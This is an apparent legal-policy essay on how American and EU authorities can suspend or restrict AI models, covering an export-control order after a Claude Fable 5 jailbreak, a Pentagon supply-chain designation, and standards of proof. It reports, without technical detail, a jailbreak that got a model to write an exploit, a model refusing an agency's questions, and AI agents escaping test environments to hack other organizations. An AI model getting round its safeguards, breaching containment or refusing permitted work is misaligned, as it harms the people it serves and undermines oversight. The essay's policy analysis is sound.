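Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, has filters that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that barred every foreign national from both models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and, as Fortune (2026) noted, Anthropic's non-citizen employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

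The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Export law could apply to users inside the United States because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first major American use of export controls directly against AI models rather than chips.

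The bureau probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export control statute. The act exempts decisions made under it from the usual administrative rules on procedure and from arbitrary and capricious review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but it can't ask a court to overturn the order just because the agency had no rational basis for it.

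### What the government alleged and why it relented

Most of what is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, but that the government had given it only verbal evidence of this.

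Anthropic gave a fuller account 18 days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

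If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick neither confirmed nor disputed the comparison in the statements that news organizations quoted. The government might still have reasonably worried that a small weakness in Fable's safeguards was a sign of a larger one to come. Only those safeguards keep Fable's users from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. However, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding one, and the Amazon technique was much narrower.

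Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government restored Mythos to some American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Access to Fable returned the next day.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, referred to several promises by Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including for future models. The filter addresses the concern about the Amazon technique, but a promise about future models does not, so it is unclear whether officials relented because they thought Fable was now safe or because they had obtained cooperation they wanted anyway.

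The role of the government's own experts is also unclear. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly. But this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which does not say whether the researchers had examined the Amazon report before the order went out.

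The order would have been hard to justify under the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, because nothing in Anthropic's account connects the vulnerabilities with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the company's best argument, that other models could do the same thing, would not have settled the question, because the definition's exclusion for public information does not cover what people can get from other such models. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause might not have prevented the order, since Commerce could say it acted to keep the models from foreigners.

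### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic concerned a disagreement over whether the company could limit how the military used Claude, not catastrophic risk from a model. The case is relevant because two courts examined how an official had decided that an AI supplier was dangerous, and they reached opposite results.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening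 to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

On 27 February, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including non-military work. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the document on 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

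### The test for a supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and covers threats from "any person".

Under § 3252, the Secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials, then determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not give the supplier the notice and hearing that contractors normally get before the government excludes them, presumably because Congress expected most of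 the suppliers to be hostile and foreign.

The government's reasoning about Anthropic was essentially contained in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic would do any of this.

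### Two courts, two results

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin compared the memorandum with the evidence. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it. The government's lawyers then backed away from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized it in the press.

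Officials had also acted as if they did not believe their own finding. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April the government was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. The department also did not identify in the record any less intrusive measure it had considered.

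Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252 and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious. She also held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process by acting before it had a chance to respond. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors, and she found that they were not harmless. Courts defer to agencies under arbitrary and capricious review, but the department's reasoning was too thin to pass.

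A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, § 4713. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and it resolved statutory ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was at stake. The majority concluded that a supplier could pose a risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read § 4713 as requiring malice, like § 3252.

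According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. Lin appears to have examined the same incidents. In her account, the first involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

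The courts also differed over procedure and motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had skipped steps that § 4713 requires before a designation, but called the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). It also concluded that the department designated Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's public statements about AI safety.

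The outcomes of these cases depended largely on how the law defined the danger. The government had little evidence of hostility, which a law about sabotage by an adversary requires. A law about what any person might do to a system is far easier to satisfy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, but the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Because every AI developer trains its own models, the statute on that reading excludes hardly any of them, and the main protection left is the official's judgment about whom to trust.

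The D.C. Circuit had signaled its deference in April, when it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military technology during an active conflict. The same reasoning would be weaker if an official withdrew a model from the public, because hospitals and businesses across the country would also be harmed.

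Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. The § 4713 designation therefore remained in force, while a permanent injunction blocked the one under § 3252. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to keep treating the § 4713 designation as an active requirement.

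### Voluntary testing before release

On 2 June, ten days before the export-control order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic had announced in April that it was limiting the release of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. That announcement alarmed some officials and led the White House to reverse course by supporting some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

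The order tells agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the cyber abilities of AI models. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). State laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The NSA would instead judge models by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

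Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which this part of the order cannot be read to authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance".

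The NSA director's decision is an official judgment about one model, but it gives nobody the power to restrict that model. Even if the director concluded that a model was extremely good at breaking into power grids, its developer could still release it the next day under the order. The developer would probably hesitate, having seen Commerce shut off two models overnight. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing the customers. A request like this can delay a model as effectively as an order, without any finding that a court could review.

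The testing is also confidential. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order provides for nondisclosure terms when developers share their models. It also lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret, since a published one would show attackers which tasks a model can do for them, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But with the benchmark secret, people outside the government cannot check whether the threshold makes sense or whether the NSA applies it equally to competing companies.

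### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor's conclusion that a model is dangerous would not require anyone to withdraw the model.

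In October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The appointment alone did not give Clayton legal power over any model. A president can coordinate agencies and direct how they use their existing powers, but generally needs a statute to order a private company to stop selling a product. Clayton could urge the Commerce Department to issue another export-control order, but Commerce would make the legal finding.

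### The arguments over speed and secrecy

The table compares the two restrictions with the voluntary testing.

| | Export-control order | Pentagon designation | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | National security, without details; Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak of Fable 5 | Sabotage or disruption of military systems | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Disclosed evidence | Verbal evidence, given to Anthropic | A four-page memorandum, which Anthropic saw only after suing | Classified benchmark |
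| Decision-maker's expertise | Commerce has AI testers, but their role before the order is unclear | Defense Secretary, advised by procurement and technology officials | NSA director, who leads an agency of cyber specialists |
| Chance to answer | None before the order; negotiations afterwards | An ultimatum, but no chance to answer the evidence; an appeal to the department afterwards | Developer consults the government before release |
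| Time to correction | 18 days | 27 days to a court's temporary block; still in force under § 4713 | No binding order to correct |

The government's case for speed is strongest for the June order. If the jailbreak had given foreign hackers the full abilities of Mythos, a week's notice would have left them another week to attack. A public warning might have sent people rushing to use the model before it became unavailable. Secrecy has a similar justification, since describing a jailbreak in detail teaches others how to do it and may reveal how the government found out.

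The Pentagon was concerned that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Its lawyers argued in May that Anthropic might cut off service at any time because of the company's "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. It is difficult to see why the department could accept the danger for that long but could not wait for Anthropic's reply, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that justified acting before the company responded.

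Some critics accept that the government needs emergency powers. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer could release a new one, because nobody knows how to prevent every such jailbreak.

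The reasons for hiding a jailbreak from the public mostly don't apply to the developer, who already has the model and needs the details to repair it. Commerce could have sent Anthropic the Amazon report in confidence along with the order, without delaying the suspension. Sometimes officials cannot share evidence even with the company because it comes from a spy or an intercepted message, and courts have separate rules for that. The case for withholding a report by Amazon's researchers is much weaker.

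Officials also lacked an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people could find the technique. An official using the scale would have to state which of these made a jailbreak dangerous, and the developer could respond to that claim. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so the government would have good reason to set the passing score itself.

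## How European Union law finds systemic risk in a model

The European Union already has some of the powers that the American bills would create. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, lets the European Commission, the Union's executive, have a general-purpose AI model restricted or taken off the European market. The Commission acts through its AI Office, whose enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

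Long before anyone considers a restriction, the Act classifies the most capable models as posing "systemic risk" and gives their developers, whom it calls providers, extra duties. A model can qualify without anyone having examined whether it is dangerous, even though the label sounds like an official finding of danger.

### Classification by computing power

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission must change this figure when technical progress makes it outdated.

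The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider may then offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the arguments if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" this, so the burden of proof is on the provider. "Sufficiently substantiated" means the provider needs evidence and not just assertions, but the Act does not say how convinced the Commission must be.

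A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a disappointing model would have a good argument against a finding of systemic risk, since it could show test results far behind those of the leading models. A company with a leading model and an excellent filter probably has a weaker argument. The filter blocks some uses of the model's capabilities but leaves the capabilities in place, and someone who stole a copy of the model could run it without the filter.

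### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training;
- the quality or size of the training data;
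- the computing power used for training, or substitutes such as its cost, duration or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
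- the number of registered end users.

"Having regard to" these criteria means that the Commission must consider them, but the Act doesn't weight them or require a model to score highly on all of them. None of them directly measures harm. The Commission could designate a mediocre model largely because thousands of businesses rely on it.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A provider that thinks the Commission misread the original evidence would have to go to court.

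### What the classification establishes

The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models. Unlike the American definition, the European one sets no minimum amount of harm, and it covers harms that cause no deaths, such as large-scale discrimination.

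Once a model is classified, Article 55 requires its provider to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The model stays on sale. A politician who announced that the EU had found a model to be a systemic risk would be using the Act's words, but listeners would probably think that officials had judged the model unsafe.

A crude rule based on computing power is easy to defend when a mistake means some extra testing for a company, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing a model that hospitals use. The Act therefore has other provisions for stronger action, with different wording about the evidence.

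### From suspicion to withdrawal

The usual path starts with a panel of independent scientists, who can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, and the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The table gives the wording at each step.

| Step | Who decides | Evidential wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting the presumption | Commission, on the provider's arguments | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" |
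| Qualified alert about a danger | Scientific panel | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
| Evaluation for systemic risk | AI Office | None; the purpose is "to investigate systemic risks" |
| Mitigation | Commission | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level" |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commission | None of its own; "necessary and appropriate", as for every measure |

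"Reason to suspect", in the Commission's *Article 90*, is a low standard, close to reasonable suspicion in American law. For an alert about a risk, though, the panel must suspect a "concrete identifiable risk". Evidence that a particular model gives working instructions for a toxin could meet that requirement, but a general worry that very large models are unpredictable could not. The panel can also issue an alert because it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification, and it then doesn't need to identify a danger.

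Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk, which implies that the office can start without one. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation. However, it can investigate systemic risks this way only in models already classified as posing them. If the panel raised an alarm about a small, unclassified model, the Commission would have to designate it first. Otherwise it could evaluate the model only to check whether the provider was complying with the Act, and only if the provider's documents had not settled the matter.

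Under *Article 93*, the Commission can demand mitigation only if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a newspaper story about the model would not be enough. "Substantiated" refers to the evidence, but "serious" could describe either how bad the harm would be or how strongly officials believe in it. "Concern" suggests something short of a conclusion, so the Commission probably doesn't have to show that the risk is more likely than not to exist. Like the American texts, Article 93 gives no figure for how probable the harm must be.

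The strongest measures in Article 93 have the least specific wording. Read literally, the article would let the Commission recall a model without the evaluation and serious concern it needs before asking for a better filter. A court would probably not accept this in an ordinary case, because European law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall harms the provider far more than a new filter does. The loose wording could still be useful in an emergency, when the Commission may have to act before it can finish an evaluation.

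The Act lets the Commission "request" these measures, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 94 applies product-safety rules that normally give providers at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases, the Commission can hear the provider afterwards. A restriction does not expire automatically, unlike a final order under the FRONTIER Act.

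Many cases may end without any finding. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The public gets a safer model sooner, but no one has established how dangerous the original model was.

### The scientific panel

The call for candidates lists alerts about systemic risk among the panel's tasks (European Commission, 2025). The panel has 60 members, the maximum under *Article 3 Selection criteria and composition of the scientific panel* (European Commission, 2025). The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. The Commission wanted expertise in subjects such as capability evaluation, cyberattacks and measuring computing power.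 It took at most three nationals of any country and, between equally qualified candidates, preferred the underrepresented gender. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

During the term, a member of the expert panel must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains that an earlier draft would have barred experts with any conflict of interest, but the final rules require only independence from providers of general-purpose models. The earlier draft might have excluded many of the people who understand the most advanced models. A former employee of an AI company can still serve under the final rules, as can someone whose research depends on a foundation that campaigns for tighter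 regulation. Members' declarations of interest are public, so a provider contesting an alert could at least point out such a connection.

The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a simple majority of all members to vote for an alert. If all 60 seats are filled, that means 31 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Twenty-five members who are certain of a danger therefore cannot issue an alert, even though 31 with a mild suspicion can. An alert about a pathogen would also need votes from experts in quite different fields, who would have to trust the biologists.

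The panel must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. It can gather information itself, but it cannot make a provider hand over documents and must ask the Commission to do that.

Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, once it has informed the European AI Board, which represents the member states. An alert gives the Commission a reason to act and makes inaction embarrassing, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to evaluate the model.

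### Enforcement up to December 2026

By early December 2026, the AI Office had used only its mildest power, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 29 August. One set went to companies the Commission has not named, about safety, security and outside testing. Another went to more than 30 companies, about copyright and their training data.

In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. The scientific panel, which had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the Union was affected and explain what they had changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe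 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had not announced a qualified alert, a designation of a model on its own initiative, an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93.

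*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from development as well as use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If it fined the companies on that basis, it would have found that they broke their duties, but not necessarily that any model was too dangerous to sell.

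### Pfizer and scientific uncertainty

No court has yet defined a "serious and substantiated concern" about an AI model. The best guide is a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers used to feed livestock in small doses to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making a related hospital medicine useless.

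Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed in 1998. The Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the Danish evidence and concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, in which the member governments vote, withdrew the drug's authorization across the Union anyway. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a risk before science has fully established it. But the court held that a ban can't rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time", and officials must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow.

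The court treated the size of a risk as a scientific question, but let the political institutions decide how much risk the public should bear. It accepted that the Council could depart from its committee's opinion, because scientists are not politically accountable. But an institution that does so must explain why, with reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies, including the World Health Organization.

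The judgment concerned public health, so a court would have to extend it to AI. The extension would be small for a model that helps people make weapons, since the AI Act also aims at a "high level of protection" of health and safety (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The judgment would be harder to apply to a risk to democracy, because experts have fewer agreed ways to measure one.

Under *Pfizer*, a theoretical argument that advanced models might escape human control would not justify a recall. Records of a model repeatedly breaking out of its test environment would be much stronger evidence, even if no catastrophe had followed. The Commission would still need to explain how such escapes could lead to harm across the Union, since breaking into one company's servers is harm on a much smaller scale.

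### If the Commission overrode its AI panel

Suppose the panel estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year. The panel advises that the safeguards are adequate, but the Commission wants to withdraw the model. The Commission could accept the estimate and decide that one in a thousand is too high when thousands of people might die. It would then disagree with the panel about what level of risk is acceptable, a judgment that *Pfizer* leaves to the political institutions. It would still have to show that withdrawal was proportionate and that a milder measure would not be enough.

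If the Commission instead claimed that the chance was one in ten, it would need scientific evidence to contradict the panel's findings. It could commission an evaluation by other experts, or show that the panel had missed a new way to bypass the safeguards. A short memorandum like the Pentagon's on Anthropic would not meet the standard.

The Commission might struggle to find equally good advice outside the panel, because it has put 60 leading specialists on it and many of the others work for the companies the Commission regulates. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate as the Lead Scientific Adviser, and even he is on the Commission's list of panel members.

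*Pfizer* would matter less if the panel voted on an alert but too few members supported it. A vote of 30 to 30 would produce no alert, but it wouldn't be an opinion that the model is safe. Unless the panel published its reasoning, the Commission would have no scientific opinion to respond to. It could still evaluate the model and rely on the results.

The Commission could also override the panel by ignoring an alert. *Pfizer* offers little guidance on this, because the Council in that case had to justify an action it had taken. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" respond. The provider would have no reason to complain, and members of the public would struggle to sue, because European courts generally hear individuals only about decisions that affect them directly and distinctively. The Commission is therefore much more likely to have to defend its science in court if it withdraws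 a model against the panel's advice than if it leaves one on sale.

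## How much proof to require, and from whom

None of the American bills or European rules gives a figure for how probable a catastrophe must be before an official may stop a model. A legislature could work one out by comparing the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use with the harm from suspending a harmless one.

The ordinary standards of proof fit the same reasoning. In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan proposed a rule, which course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare summarise. A court should convict when

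*P* × (harm of acquitting a guilty person) > (1 − *P*) × (harm of convicting an innocent one),

where *P* is the probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the court should convict whenever *P* is above 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse, *P* must exceed 10/11, or about 91%, which is close to the usual figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

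### The break-even chance of catastrophe

An official who suspends a model accepts a certain cost to avoid an uncertain loss. The suspension is worth its cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *S*.

Suspending the model breaks even when *p* = *S* / (*e* × *L*), where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe if the model stays in use, *e* is the share of that risk that the suspension removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *S* is the cost of suspending.

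In an example with invented figures, suspending a model for a year costs $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The suspension removes only half the risk, because some attackers would switch to other models. It breaks even if the chance of a catastrophe that year without the suspension is 2 / (0.5 × 500), which is 0.8%, or 1 in 125. If the chance is higher, the official should suspend the model, even if a catastrophe is still unlikely.

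The answer is very different for a disaster that only just meets the American definition of catastrophic risk. If the loss is $1 billion, the suspension saves at most $0.5 billion even when the disaster is certain, so on these costs alone, no probability of disaster justifies spending $2 billion. The definition's other threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, gives a similar result. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, which makes 51 deaths equivalent to about $660 million. An official can therefore show that a model meets the definition without showing that suspending it is worthwhile.

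A narrower order might still be justified. The table compares the full suspension with a $20 million restriction, perhaps one that blocks virology questions from anonymous users. Each is assumed to halve the risk.

| Loss from the catastrophe | Break-even chance for the $2 billion suspension | Break-even chance for the $20 million restriction |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | None | 4% |
| $20 billion | 20% | 0.2% |
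| $100 billion | 4% | 0.04% |
| $500 billion | 0.8% | 0.008% |

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow reached a similar conclusion about laws that regulate future conduct, such as licensing. The level of proof required to block an activity should be very high when the activity could do little harm compared with its benefits, and very low when it could do great harm. He gives the example of a driving examiner, who should be much surer that an applicant is fit to drive if the applicant will carry hazardous substances. The preponderance standard doesn't account for this difference because it depends only on which conclusion is more likely.

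Kaplow also warns against ignoring how common dangerous cases are. If 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, only about 8% of the flagged models are dangerous. A flag alone falls far short of a preponderance of the evidence, but it could still justify a precaution that imposes little burden.

### What the formula leaves out

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p*. In the illustration, an official who puts the chance at 0.3% and another who puts it at 3% would make opposite decisions, and they might have no way to settle who was right. The choice of *L* can matter even more. If *L* is the loss from human extinction, valued at $500 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 125,000. Hardly anyone could rule out a risk that small for any advanced model, so an official could justify suspending all of them.

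Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* argued that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods, both for deciding cases and for designing procedures. This warning applies most strongly to an official deciding one case, who can choose the inputs that give the desired answer. A legislature setting a general standard has less reason to choose inputs this way, and it can at least use the formula to see which assumptions matter.

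The formula also treats money and time as recoverable. A developer can relaunch a suspended model, but nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic. This is a reason to act at a somewhat lower probability than the formula gives. But some harm from suspensions is permanent too. For instance, a patient may die because a hospital lost a diagnostic tool.

*S* is easy to underestimate. The developer can document its lost revenue, but the model's users are scattered, and many of them get far more from it than they pay. A suspension may also help attackers if it stops security teams from finding flaws in their own software, in which case *e* could even be negative.

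Rival developers also reduce *e*. If Anthropic was right that other models could reproduce what the Fable 5 jailbreak had unlocked, *e* was close to zero for that threat, and no realistic value of *p* could justify the order on the basis of that threat. A long suspension might also let a less careful company take the lead. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a 2026 study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar for the research organization RAND, describes the effectiveness of legal measures against these harms as uncertain. An official's estimate of *e* is therefore likely to be a guess, though officials may argue about it much less than about *p*.

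Some harms come from having the power at all. An official who wants to punish a company can claim that a catastrophe is slightly more likely than it is, and outsiders will struggle to prove otherwise when the required probability is below 1%. Developers may also invest less if they fear a mistaken suspension, but a credible threat of suspension gives them a reason to build better safeguards. Kaplow points out that when a prohibition influences what people do beforehand, the right standard has to account for both effects.

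False alarms would be common even if officials estimated every risk perfectly. Of 125 models suspended at the break-even point in the illustration, about 124 would have caused no catastrophe that year. The public would see the suspensions but not the disaster that one of them might have prevented. After a dozen such cases, companies might resist orders and politicians might repeal the power. An official who expects to need the power again should therefore hesitate to use it on a marginal case.

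### Requiring strong proof of a small chance

The break-even chance doesn't settle how sure the official must be of the facts behind the estimate, such as whether ordinary users can get round a model's safeguards.

Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe if users can get round them, and treat the risk as negligible if they can't. An official with confidence *c* that they can has an overall estimate of *c* × *q*. The suspension is worth its cost when

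*c* > *S* / (*e* × *L* × *q*).

In the illustration this is 0.8% divided by *q*. If a working bypass would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe, the official needs to be 80% confident that the bypass works, about the level lawyers associate with clear and convincing evidence. If it would mean a 5% chance, 16% confidence is enough, less than the usual figure for reasonable suspicion.

So a law can sensibly require strong proof of the facts but only a small probability of harm. Similarly, a bridge inspector measures a crack carefully before closing the bridge, but doesn't have to show that the bridge will probably fall this year.

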